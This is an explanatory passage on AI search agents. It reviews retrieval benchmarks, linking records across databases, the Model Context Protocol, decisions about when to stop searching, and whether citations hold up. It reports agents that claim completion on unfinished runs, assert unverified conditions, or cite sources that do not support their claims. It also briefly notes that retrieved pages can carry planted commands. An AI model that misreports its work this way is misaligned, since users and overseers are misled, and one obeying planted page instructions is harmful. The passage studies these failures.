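| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% |

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents instead of having it search, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly. Nearly all of its failures when searching therefore came from not finding the evidence. These failures depend on the model as well as the retriever, because the model writes the queries. With the same embedding retriever, GPT-5 answered correctly twice as often as GPT-4.1 and ran about 22 searches per question, compared with 9. Qwen3-32B answered 83% correctly when given the documents, but searched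 less than once per question on average when it had to find them itself.

### Giving the retriever the agent's reasoning

An agent's queries are often vague out of context. In one BrowseComp-Plus run, an agent looking for a musician searched for "backroom studio early 2010s euphoric", and an ordinary embedding retriever returned pages about video game studios. The agent had been much clearer in its reasoning just before the query, where it noted that the award in the question was a Grammy and guessed that the style was progressive house.

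Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AgentIR*, a paper from March, built a retriever that converts the reasoning and the query into one vector. They trained it on 5,238 searches from an agent's successful runs on other questions. A language model that knew the right answers had ranked the results of these searches, which supplied examples of good and bad documents. The open agent Tongyi DeepResearch then gave these results on BrowseComp-Plus:

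| Retriever | Correct answers | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.0% | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 48.7% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 50.7% | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B with reranking | 55.7% | 28.9 |
| AgentIR-4B | 66.3% | 25.9 |

AgentIR-4B is a further-trained version of Qwen3-Embedding-4B, so those two rows give the cleanest comparison. Adding the reasoning without further training raised accuracy by 6.9 points, and training without the reasoning raised it by 10.7. The training helped all three agents in the study, but with GLM-4.7, adding the reasoning had almost no effect until the retriever had been trained to use it.

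Accuracy fell to 60.0% when the retriever also received earlier queries, reasoning and documents. The agent's latest reasoning already summarises what it has established and leaves out most of its abandoned guesses, which the full history includes.

### Search providers and search budgets

For the live web, OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* comparison of August 2026 held the model fixed and varied the search provider and the number of turns the agent could use. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models. These are some of its results:

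| Model and search provider | 1 turn | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Perplexity | 35.8% | 66.5% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Parallel | 30.8% | 57.8% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, Exa | 29.4% | 52.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Perplexity | 33.7% | 57.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Exa | 33.0% | 48.0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Parallel | 23.7% | 42.5% | 56.0% |

The turn budget made a far bigger difference than the search provider. Going from 1 turn to 25 added more than 50 points to Opus 5's score with every provider, while the best and worst providers were 7 points apart at 25 turns. That gap still matters near the top of the scale, because Opus 5 got 17.8% of questions wrong with Exa and 11.0% with Perplexity. For the weaker Luna model, the gap between providers was 18 points.

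The runs used different numbers of questions, from about 100 to more than 1,200, so small differences in score mean little. The models also saw only excerpts of pages, so a provider that picks better excerpts would score higher than another that found the same pages.

### Whether stronger agents need a better retriever

Two studies from May 2026 suggest that a capable agent can manage with very simple search. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) again tested BM25 on BrowseComp-Plus. They raised k₁ from 0.9 to 25, which suits long documents because ten occurrences of a word then earn 7.4 times as many points as one. They also let the agent page through up to 1,000 results and open documents. When the same judge graded all three agents, GPT-5 with this setup answered 74.6% of the questions correctly, the original BM25 agent 58.3%, and the original embedding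 agent 73.0%. GPT-5.5 reached 83.1%.

This shows that the first BM25 results were too low, but not that BM25 is as good as embedding search, because the embedding agent had neither the deep result lists nor the tool for opening documents. Hsu and colleagues also chose their settings using 100 of the test's own questions. Their most useful finding is that the model still has to pick out the evidence after the search returns it. About 94% of the supporting documents appeared somewhere in the search results for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5, yet Haiku answered only 54.8% of the questions correctly.

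Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, removed the retriever. Their agent searched the files with command-line tools such as grep, which lists every line that contains a given string or pattern. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it answered 80.0% of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for an agent with an embedding retriever. It also cost 29% less. It got 176 questions right that the other agent got wrong, but in 142 of those the other agent had retrieved at least one document containing the answer. Its main advantage was in checking exact details and following them up.

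This approach doesn't scale, because every broad search has to scan the whole collection. When Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to the collection, accuracy on 100 questions had dropped by 13.6 points at 200,000 documents and was 37.5% at 400,000. Later systems use an index again. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026), BM25 selects a limited set of documents, and the agent explores them with command-line tools. The system in *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) runs fine-grained searches on an index, and its accuracy stayed between 70% and 74% as the collection grew from 100,000 to 800,000 documents. Even 800,000 documents is tiny compared with the web. *CORE* (2026) describes a version of BrowseComp-Plus with 553 million.

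A company's own files are often a more manageable size. The French AI company Mistral tested its search product on 150 questions about 368 financial filings. According to Mistral's *Agentic Search. More accurate and efficient results from your AI systems* (2026), the model GLM-5.2 answered 26.7% correctly with a single retrieval. Letting it search repeatedly added 52.6 percentage points, and tools for opening, navigating and searching inside documents added another 6.7. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but as in the OpenRouter results, most of the gain came from repeated searching.

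However, each additional search tends to find fewer new documents. *ITER* (2026) examined 26,482 runs by Tongyi DeepResearch and found that an agent's successive queries tend to resemble each other. An average of 7.6 of the top ten documents were new to the agent on the second search, but only 3.9 were new from the eighth search onward. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026) found that agents often repeated earlier queries, whichever retriever they used.

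Rephrasing helps least when the right document doesn't resemble any obvious query. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 184 computer scientists which earlier papers had helped their projects, or could have, and tested whether retrievers could find those papers from the original research question. The papers the scientists chose were no more similar to the question than related papers they had rejected. The best embedding model put 48% of the chosen papers in its top 20, while the best agent managed 42%, even though it could query an embedding retriever repeatedly. Rewriting the questions with GPT-4.1 didn't consistently improve the results, and searching with imaginary abstracts it had written made them much worse.

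The search tool also mattered a great deal in this test, at least for an older model. A GPT-4.1 agent came across only 8% of the chosen papers when it searched with grep, compared with 46% when it used an embedding retriever. With Claude Fable 5.1, the two tools did about equally well, each placing roughly half the papers in the top 20. This could mean stronger models depend less on the retriever, but Kim and colleagues warn that the finished projects may have been in Fable 5.1's training data. An agent that has memorized which papers to look for can find them with almost any tool.

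## Choosing, querying and joining several repositories

A company usually stores its information in several kinds of repository. For example, it might keep project files in a document store, orders in a database and conversations in a messaging app. An agent that needs facts from more than one of them has to choose the right repositories, query each one in a form it accepts, and work out which records in one correspond to records in another.

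### A server's specifications, step by step

Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG*, give an example that defeats a single search: "What are the specs of the server used in Project X?" The documents about Project X mention only a server's ID, and the specifications are in another database. With some invented details, an agent could answer the question like this:

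1. Learn what each repository holds. The agent reads a short description of each one. The document store contains project files, and the inventory database has one row for each machine.
2. Choose where to start. Only the project files connect Project X to a server, so the agent begins there.
3. Search the files for "Project X server". One page says that the project runs on SRV-0417 in Leeds.
4. Read the inventory database's schema, which is the list of its tables and columns. A table called `machines` has columns for the asset tag, site, number of processor cores and memory.
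5. Put the ID into the next query: `SELECT cores, memory_gb FROM machines WHERE asset_tag = 'SRV-0417'`. The database returns no rows.
6. Match the names. A few sample rows show that asset tags in this database consist of a site code and a number. The agent concludes that the Leeds machine is LDS/417, runs the query again, and gets 64 cores and 512 GB of memory.

The query in step 5 is in SQL, the standard language for databases made up of tables. Turning a question into such a query is known as text-to-SQL. Other kinds of repository need other kinds of query:

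| Repository | Example of a query |
|---|---|
| Document collection | `Project X server` |
| Database of tables | `SELECT cores FROM machines WHERE asset_tag = 'LDS/417'` |
| Graph database, which stores things and the links between them | `MATCH (:Project {name: 'Project X'})-[:RUNS_ON]->(s:Server) RETURN s.asset_tag` |
| Online service with an API (a fixed set of requests that other software can send) | `get_server(asset_tag="LDS/417")` |

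These queries also fail in different ways. An embedding search returns its nearest passages even if none of them is relevant, whereas an exact SQL query with a slightly wrong ID usually returns nothing. The empty result in step 5 alerted the agent to the mismatch.

### How a wrong match produces a confident false answer

Suppose in step 6 the agent keeps only the number and looks for any asset tag ending in 417. Each site numbers its own machines, so the query returns both DUB/417 in Dublin and LDS/417 in Leeds. The agent takes the first row and reports that Project X's server has 16 cores and 64 GB of memory, citing the project page and the inventory database. Both citations are real, the SQL ran without an error, and the row is accurate, but it describes a different machine. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to repeat the match, because each source looks fine when checked separately.

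Statisticians call this problem record linkage. In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out what became the standard method, which compares two records field by field and adds up the evidence. If two records agree on a field, that agreement contributes

weight = log₂(m / u)

where m is the probability that records of the same thing agree on the field, and u is the probability that records of different things agree on it by chance. If m is 0.95 for both fields, a matching site that a quarter of all machines share adds 1.9, while a matching serial number with a one in 10,000 chance of coinciding adds 13.2. A disagreement contributes log₂((1 − m) / (1 − u)), so a different site would subtract 3.9, which would have counted against the Dublin machine.

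Another common method counts the single-character edits needed to turn one name into the other. This works well for misspelled names, such as "Jon Smith" for "John Smith", which are one edit apart, but badly for IDs, because SRV-0417 and SRV-0418 are also one edit apart and identify different machines.

### How well agents join databases

*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) identifies mismatched IDs as one of four recurring difficulties, based on interviews with six companies that were building data agents. The researchers then built the Data Agent Benchmark, a test with 104 questions about 17 datasets. Every question requires at least two databases, and 73% require the agent to reconcile IDs that don't match. In a simple case, the same book is `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in another. In harder cases, the researchers randomly swapped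 similar characters, such as 0 and O, separately in each table, so no single rule could repair the IDs.

Each agent attempted every question five times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the right answer in 57% of attempts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48%. GPT-5.5 was right at least once in five attempts on 70% of the questions. These figures may be slightly too high, because the grading software accepted any response that contained the right answer, even if it also contained wrong information.

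Some agents didn't notice the matching problem. On a set of government spending data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 53.5 tool calls per attempt and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 48.9 when given a written hint about the damaged IDs. Without the hint, the averages fell to 39.4 and 22.7, and the agents returned wrong answers without discovering the damage. A run with few tool calls can therefore mean that the agent missed the problem.

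However, hints did not reliably help. Across the whole test, removing them changed accuracy by no more than 4 percentage points, and two of the three agents did slightly better without them. In one case, a hint about mismatched IDs, which was unrelated to the question, made an agent abandon a correct answer.

Ma and colleagues had a language model classify the wrong answers. It attributed 57% to mistakes in carrying out the plan, 31% to a bad plan and only 11% to choosing the wrong data. One program searched medical records for "MALE" and also counted every "FEMALE". A second model found bad plans almost as common as faulty execution, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but it also attributed only 13% of cases to choosing the wrong data.

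### Choosing from a large catalogue

Choosing the data was relatively easy in that test because each question came with at most six databases. Traditional text-to-SQL tests name the database, so the system doesn't have to choose one. The best systems score 91.2% on one of these tests, Spider, but Ma and colleagues cite evidence that more than half of the items in two other well-known sets have annotation errors. High text-to-SQL scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent can find the data it needs among a company's databases.

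*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) tests whether agents can work out which databases to use for a request, given a catalogue of 11 to 166. One of its 815 tasks asks for the vocal types in a song that shares its title with a particular film. The agent has to find the film's title (*Badlands*) in one database and use it to query a second database about songs.

| What the agent had to get right | Best score |
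|---|---|
| The exact set of databases | 60.6% |
| The set, the type of task and any dependencies between queries | 34.7% |
| All of this and the result of every query | 17.0% |

The three scores come from different configurations, and the last includes runs in which the agent could ask the user a question. Without that option, the best result for a complete workflow was 11.5%.

Finding most of the databases a task needs is often not enough. For tasks that required several independent databases, the first ten results of a catalogue search included 84% of the databases needed, but the complete set for only 61% of the tasks. Simple probability explains much of the difference. If a task needs three databases and a search has an independent 84% chance of finding each one, it finds all three only 59% of the time.

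Agents chose databases much more accurately when they could explore the catalogue. Averaged over seven models, they chose the exact set 22% of the time from a fixed selection of information and 54% of the time when they could keep searching and inspecting databases, though the procedures also differed in other ways, including how much computing they used. On 105 deliberately ambiguous requests, asking the user one question raised the share of exact choices from 18–20% to 58–61%, depending on the model, but the user was simulated and gave prepared answers.

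The low scores for complete workflows are harder to interpret. Some requests leave out conditions that the expected queries contain, and Luo and colleagues could not separate the effect of unclear wording from the agents' mistakes. Only 22 tasks require passing a value from one database to the next, so *DSABench* also provides little evidence about long chains. But joining data was also one of the main difficulties in *DataSpace* (2026), which used 410 analysis tasks on collections of mixed data. The best combination of model and harness answered 66.3% correctly.

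### The Model Context Protocol

Before an agent can query a repository, someone has to connect the two. If every application needs its own connector for every repository, 10 applications and 20 repositories require 200 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each repository needs only one, for a total of 30. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is such a standard. An MCP server is a program that offers access to a repository or other service as a set of tools, and an MCP client is the part of the agent's harness that communicates with the server.

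Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, defines what a tool description contains. For the inventory database, a description might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | `get_server` |
| Description | Returns the specifications of one machine |
| Input schema | `asset_tag`: text, required |
| Output schema (optional) | `cores` and `memory_gb`: numbers |
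| Annotations (optional) | This tool only reads data |

The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool descriptions. The harness places these in the model's context window. When the model chooses a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, here `get_server` and `LDS/417`. The server returns the result as text, images or structured data, with a marker that shows whether the call failed. If the model makes a mistake it can correct, such as a date in the wrong format, the error message should explain the problem so the model can try again.

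A July 2026 version of the protocol removed sessions, so a server can no longer rely on an open connection to link one call to the next. Instead, the server can return an ID, such as one for a shopping basket, which the model must carry into later calls, as in the Project X example. But an unknown basket ID should produce an error, whereas the asset tag of the wrong machine produces a valid answer about that machine.

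MCP is now widely used. In its release post, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported nearly half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits, though automated systems can download the same kit many times. The Decoder reported that the research agents Google released in April use MCP to reach private data.

The standard leaves most of the reasoning to the agent. It specifies how to describe a tool, but not which tool suits a question or whether the description is accurate. If two servers each offer a tool called `search`, the client has to tell them apart, perhaps by adding a prefix. An output schema lets the client check that a memory value is a number, but not that it belongs to the right machine. The protocol also doesn't establish that SRV-0417 on one server and LDS/417 on another refer to the same machine.

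### When there are too many tools

Connecting more repositories also adds more tool descriptions to the context window. If each takes 300 tokens, 500 tools take up 150,000 tokens before the agent has read any documents. The descriptions normally stay in the context at every step, which leaves less room for evidence. Similar tools also become harder to tell apart as their number grows. The current MCP specification recommends that servers always list their tools in the same order, so that a model provider can reuse its earlier processing of the list. This reuse lowers the cost, but the descriptions still take up the same amount of context.

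One remedy is to let the model search for tools. The harness keeps the tool descriptions in an index outside the context window and gives the model a single search tool. For the Project X question, the model might search for "server hardware" and receive three descriptions instead of 500. As in document retrieval, the search can miss relevant results, and the model is unlikely to use a tool whose description the search fails to find.

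Another remedy is to let the model write a program that calls the tools. To find the total memory of 200 machines, for example, the program can fetch each machine's specifications, add up the numbers and return only the total, so the individual specifications never enter the context window. If the harness also supplies the tools as files of code, the model can open just the descriptions it needs. But a program can hide mistakes, because the total alone does not show that three of the machines were the wrong ones.

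Ma and colleagues found some evidence that answering a question with one large program costs less than using many small commands. GPT-5.5 usually wrote one large program, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the work into many small commands. The full set of runs cost $484 with GPT-5.5 and $705 with Sonnet, which was less accurate. The two models also differ in price and ability, so their approaches may explain only part of the difference in cost.

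### Tests with live tools

*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can choose and combine tools on real MCP servers. It has 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools, and 98.6% of the tasks require at least two servers. The requests never name a tool. In one task, a user wants the abstract of a research paper on advertising, along with the date and location of the company's own most successful campaign. An older model, GLM 4.5, found the paper but looked for the campaign in an unrelated database about construction companies, and reported that it found no campaign data. GPT-5 found the data in a Notion database, including a three-way tie for the most successful campaign.

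A grading model checks each answer against a list of facts and gives full, half or no credit for each. An answer passes with an average of at least 75%, so one with three correct facts out of four passes. Here are the latest top scores from Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard:

| Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | 88.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% |

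Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the order of the top three means little. The best model in the original paper had a pass rate of 82.2%.

Across the 20 models in that paper, picking the wrong tool caused only 9% of failures. Nearly two-thirds came from problems such as misunderstanding the request, stopping too early or drawing the wrong conclusion from the results. Two of the newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, rarely stopped too early, but 20% and 25% of their failures, respectively, came from combining the results incorrectly.

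*MCP-Atlas* provides little evidence about tool overload, because each task offers the model only 6 to 37 tools, 15 on average. Bandi and colleagues also did not measure how scores change without the irrelevant tools. High scores therefore show that models can use a small set of tools well, but not that they can handle hundreds at once.

### Google's Cross-Corpus Retrieval

Google's Cross-Corpus Retrieval, released as a public preview in June 2026, searches several document collections and divides the work among specialised agents. A root agent receives the question and delegates it. A planner decides which collections to search, a query rewriter turns the question into several simpler searches, and a search agent runs them. Another agent checks whether the results are sufficient and can request further searches. Finally, a synthesis agent writes the answer. Because it can search repeatedly,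 the system can find a server's ID in one collection and then look for its specifications in another.

Rashtchian and Juan tested the system on 824 multi-hop questions about 2,676 PDF documents. One question was which of the two most-watched American television season finales was longer, and by how much. The system had to identify the finales as those of *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, then find their running times. To test how the system chose among collections, they added three irrelevant ones, so the planner had to decide where to search. The system answered 90.1% of the questions correctly, almost as many as when it had only the right collection, and took about the same time.

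This is good evidence that irrelevant collections did not distract the system much. But because all the answers were in the same collection, a planner that always chose it would have done just as well, so the result is not evidence that the system can join information from several repositories. The server question is harder because it requires two repositories and an ID that connects them.

Microsoft offers a comparable product in its Azure search service. A language model splits a question into smaller ones, and the service sends them all to the available sources at the same time. This suits a request for a hotel near a beach and vegetarian restaurants, with airport transport, but not the Project X question, whose second query depends on the first. Searching many sources is expensive. In Microsoft's example, 2,000 questions with three searches each require the service to rerank 300,000 passages.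 Microsoft advises customers to reduce the number of sources where they can.

### Text and tables in the same documents

Even a single collection can require record matching if its documents contain tables. Databricks, which sells data software, built *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) from 89,000 pages of US Treasury bulletins covering almost a century. Its 133 questions require agents to combine text with figures from tables. The tables have several levels of headings, their units change over time, and later issues often revise earlier figures, so an agent must check that two numbers measure the same thing before comparing them. In March 2026, agents with access to the documents averaged 34.1%. Scores improved by an average of 16.1% relative to the originals when Databricks' own software converted the documents into a more structured form, which suggests that some failures came from reading the tables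 rather than reasoning about them.

A second version has 90 questions about roughly 120,000 pages of Treasury accounts. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 37.5% in their makers' own harnesses and 52.8% with Databricks' Genie system. Databricks wrote the test and sells Genie, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. Still, the 15-point gain with the same models suggests that much of the difficulty lies in how the harness finds and presents the data.

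### OpenAI's Data agent and access permissions

OpenAI's Data agent, released in September 2026, applies these methods to a company's own data. It grew out of an internal system that gives more than 3,500 OpenAI staff access to 70,000 datasets. According to Kerner, OpenAI found that locating the right table could take longer than the analysis. The internal system helps by combining table schemas with staff notes, an analysis of the code that produces each table, and a memory of earlier corrections.

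According to OpenAI's *Now everyone can put data to work* (2026), the commercial version uses each company's definitions of its business terms. Two departments can both report "active customers" when one counts people who logged in and the other counts people who paid. Joining their tables without checking the definitions would produce a wrong number even if every customer ID matched. The agent assembles this background information for each task and does not keep a permanent combined record.

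OpenAI told Kerner that it compares the agent's results with those of its internal tools, but it gave no figures and did not publish a benchmark. Widespread use inside OpenAI shows that staff find the system helpful, but not how often it joins the wrong records. The people who rely on it most may also be the least able to check the SQL.

Access permissions can also change an answer. Administrators choose which repositories the Data agent can reach, and its queries follow the restrictions on the user's account, down to individual tables, rows and columns. These limits protect private data, but if a sales manager can see only the European rows, a query for "total sales" may return the European total without an error. The agent has to detect and report that rows are missing, or the manager may mistake a regional figure for the company's.

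## Weighing evidence and deciding when to stop

After each lookup, an agent has to judge whether the text it found settles the question. If not, it can search again, answer anyway or say that it doesn't know. This is harder when sources disagree or copy each other, and a wrong judgement can put an error into the final answer even if every search worked.

### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls retrieved text sufficient for a question if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. The answer must be plausible given the text, but it doesn't have to be true. A system can therefore apply the definition without knowing the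 right answer, but a page with a clear false answer also counts as sufficient.

Given the definition of sufficient context and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues used it to sort questions from three test sets by whether they had sufficient context. In MuSiQue, 55.4% of the questions did not, even though the dataset supplies the passages.

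When the context was insufficient, models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined to answer. Retrieval also made them decline less often overall. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without retrieved text but only 18.6% with it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84.1% to 52%. Some of this drop is expected, because retrieval supplies answers the models lacked, but some of it is misplaced confidence.

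Declining whenever the context is insufficient would be a poor remedy, because the stronger models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. They sometimes guessed a yes-or-no answer or combined a retrieved fragment with something learned in training. Joren and colleagues got better results by using both the sufficiency label and the model's stated confidence to decide when to decline, which raised accuracy on the questions the models answered by 2–10%. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are out of date.

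### When another search is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the agent's current answer is right, p′ the chance after one more search, and c the cost of the search as a fraction of the value of a right answer. Looking one step ahead, the agent should search again if

p′ − p > c

A search can help only by changing the answer. Suppose it has a 10% chance of replacing a wrong answer with the right one and a 2% chance of doing the reverse. It then raises the chance of a correct answer by 8 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if the system requires a gain of at least 5 points per search, but not if it requires 10.

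Looking only one step ahead fails on multi-hop questions. In the castle question, learning that Jane Siberry was born in Toronto barely improves the answer until the agent also searches for castles in Toronto, so the agent has to value the two searches together. It also has to estimate all these probabilities. A simpler rule is "satisficing", which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021), the searcher stops at the first satisfactory option, or at an upper limit if it finds none. For a search agent, a satisfactory answer could be one that meets every condition in the question, with evidence for each.

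### Agents that search too long

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) broke the search tool to find out when agents give up. Seven agents answered HotpotQA questions, normally with a limit of eight actions. In some runs the tool returned only paragraphs from unrelated questions. In others it failed at first and then recovered, so giving up immediately was not always right. The researchers asked each agent to assess each result in a separate copy of the conversation, so that asking did not affect the run.

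The agents called a broken tool's results useless 97–100% of the time, but they rarely acted on that judgement. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one of them by itself. When the harness made it answer at that point, it got 114 right, presumably from memory.

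Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped, but mostly didn't make them base that decision on the evidence. When smaller models were told their action limit, they kept going until the last permitted action, and doubling the limit made them take twice as long without improving their accuracy. A penalty of 0.05 per call, against a reward of 1 for a right answer, did not fix this. A rule in the harness did, by leaving the agent no option but to answer after five useless results in a row. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate, averaged over working and broken tools, from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that based its stopping even partly on the evidence without any prompting, which may mean that stronger models are improving at this.

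Some agents keep searching after they have the answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers placed the decisive passage in the context window of an agent running on a Nemotron model. In 19 of 51 runs, the agent still searched until it reached its limit of 20 rounds.

### Illusory completion

Agents also stop too early. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, collected 215 questions, each with at least three conditions that an agent can check separately. They call an answer underverified if the retrieved evidence contradicts a condition or leaves it unsupported. The underlying mistake, which they call "illusory completion," is to treat a question as solved while some conditions remain open.

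To detect it, a separate model read each trajectory and recorded what the evidence showed and what the agent appeared to believe about every candidate answer and condition. People checked its verdicts on underverified answers and found them 93% accurate.

| Agent | Correct answers | Underverified answers |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 13.0% | 93.5% |
| WebExplorer | 36.3% | 72.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% |
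| ReAct with gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% |
| The same, with a running checklist | 50.7% | 49.8% |

The two columns overlap because an agent can answer correctly without fully verifying its answer. Tongyi DeepResearch did this on 19% of the questions, which is a third of those it answered correctly.

Ko and colleagues found four patterns. Suppose a question asks for a novelist who was born in Lisbon, trained as a doctor and won a certain prize. In a bare assertion, the agent states that its candidate trained as a doctor, although no page confirms it. In an overlooked refutation, a page gives the birthplace as Porto, but the agent keeps the candidate anyway. In stagnation, the agent repeats similar searches about the prize, learns nothing and then answers. In a premature exit, the agent never considers the prize at all. Search training reduced premature exits and bare assertions, but overlooked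 refutations became more common and stagnation persisted.

The checklist in the last row of the table shows which conditions the evidence supports, contradicts or leaves open. The model that runs the agent also updates the checklist, in a separate step after every search. The checklist added 11.6 points of accuracy, while forcing the same agent to search longer added only 2.2 points and took about 27 more turns. Tongyi DeepResearch gained only 2.2 points from the checklist, but its average number of turns fell from 48 to 17.

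Newer models still stop early in other kinds of work. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on tasks where the best product was deep in the search results. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hard tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol bought an acceptable but inferior product from page 1 of 88. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that handle patients' cases, 32% of the final summaries that clearly claimed completion came from unfinished runs.

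Searching too long and stopping too early can both happen because the agent responds to something other than the state of the evidence, such as the number of actions left or the first plausible candidate. This shared cause would explain why the checklist reduced both searches and unchecked answers.

### When sources disagree

Even a complete search can return pages that contradict each other. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) argue that the right response depends on why the pages differ. They collected about nine Google results for each of 458 questions. Two trained annotators classified the results for each question and settled their disagreements, and a third reviewed the outcome.

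| Relation between the sources | Example question | Appropriate answer | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Give the answer directly | 161 |
| Compatible answers to different readings | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine them | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 115 |
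| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Prefer the latest figure | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the false source | 5 |

With an ordinary prompt, models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba gave the appropriate kind of answer 59–68% of the time. Telling them the type of conflict between the sources raised this by 24 points on average. When they first had to identify the type themselves, the gain was only 9 points, and the best model identified the type correctly only 65% of the time. Much of the difficulty is therefore recognising why sources disagree.

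Conflicting opinions were the hardest case. Gemini 2.5 Flash handled 36% of them appropriately, and when it failed, it had often presented only one side or clearly favoured one. Identifying the type of conflict first raised this to 73%, but slightly lowered the model's score on questions without a conflict. The test has only five cases of misinformation, so it provides almost no evidence about how well models reject false pages. Two pages can also appear to conflict because they describe different things with the same name, which is a failure of record matching.

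Dates help an agent spot outdated information, but a page can be newer than its facts. An article from this year may repeat a count from 2022, so the agent should look for the date of the count itself.

A retrieved page can also contradict what the model learned in training, and neither is always more reliable. A current page is usually better than memory for a figure that changes, such as the number of countries with same-sex marriage. But the model's memory of the date the Titanic sailed draws on many documents, so a single page with a different date is more likely to be wrong. In either case, the agent can look for a third source. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports a study suggesting that leading models rarely face this choice on established search tests, because they mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have. Their performance fell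 sharply when they had to go beyond what they knew.

### Why five copies count as one source

Agreement between pages is good evidence only if the pages reached their conclusions independently. Bayes' rule shows how much this matters:

odds after reading = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is how many times more likely a page is to make the claim if it is true than if it is false, given what the earlier pages say. Suppose the claim starts at even odds and r is 4 for a page based on original reporting. One such page raises the probability to 80%. Five independent ones multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024, which raises it to 99.9%. But if four of the pages are unchecked copies of the fifth, they would repeat its claim whether or not it was true, so their r is 1 and the probability stays at 80%.

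Copied pages tend to appear together in search results because they contain the same words and so get similar scores. Identical phrasing, a shared unusual error, or links to the same original are signs of copying. An agent that counts each page as separate evidence will be overconfident, and it may favor an old figure repeated on five pages over one new count. It should trace each claim to its original source and count those sources.

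### Whether citations support their sentences

A claim can be false even when the source it cites supports it. *CompareDR* (2026), a test of research reports, has its grading model judge separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the evidence as a whole does. The grader must also ignore any instructions in the sources. Every system that reads retrieved text must do the same, because anyone who writes a page can put commands in it.

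Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked citations from 14 models on 130 research questions. For the leading models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the cited page supported the specific claim less often, ranging from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. The scoring may also contribute, because it judges each pair of sentence and citation separately. A sentence that correctly combines information from two pages can therefore fail both checks, and longer searches probably produce more such sentences.

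Cited papers often support only part of a claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of unsolved biomedical questions, a grading model checked 4,649 citations that three open models made to real papers. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and did not support it in 15.9%. A second grading model found no support in 10.6% of cases. A yes-or-no check can therefore make citations look worse than they are, though a reader who trusts a partly supported claim may still be misled.

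### Where research agents introduce errors

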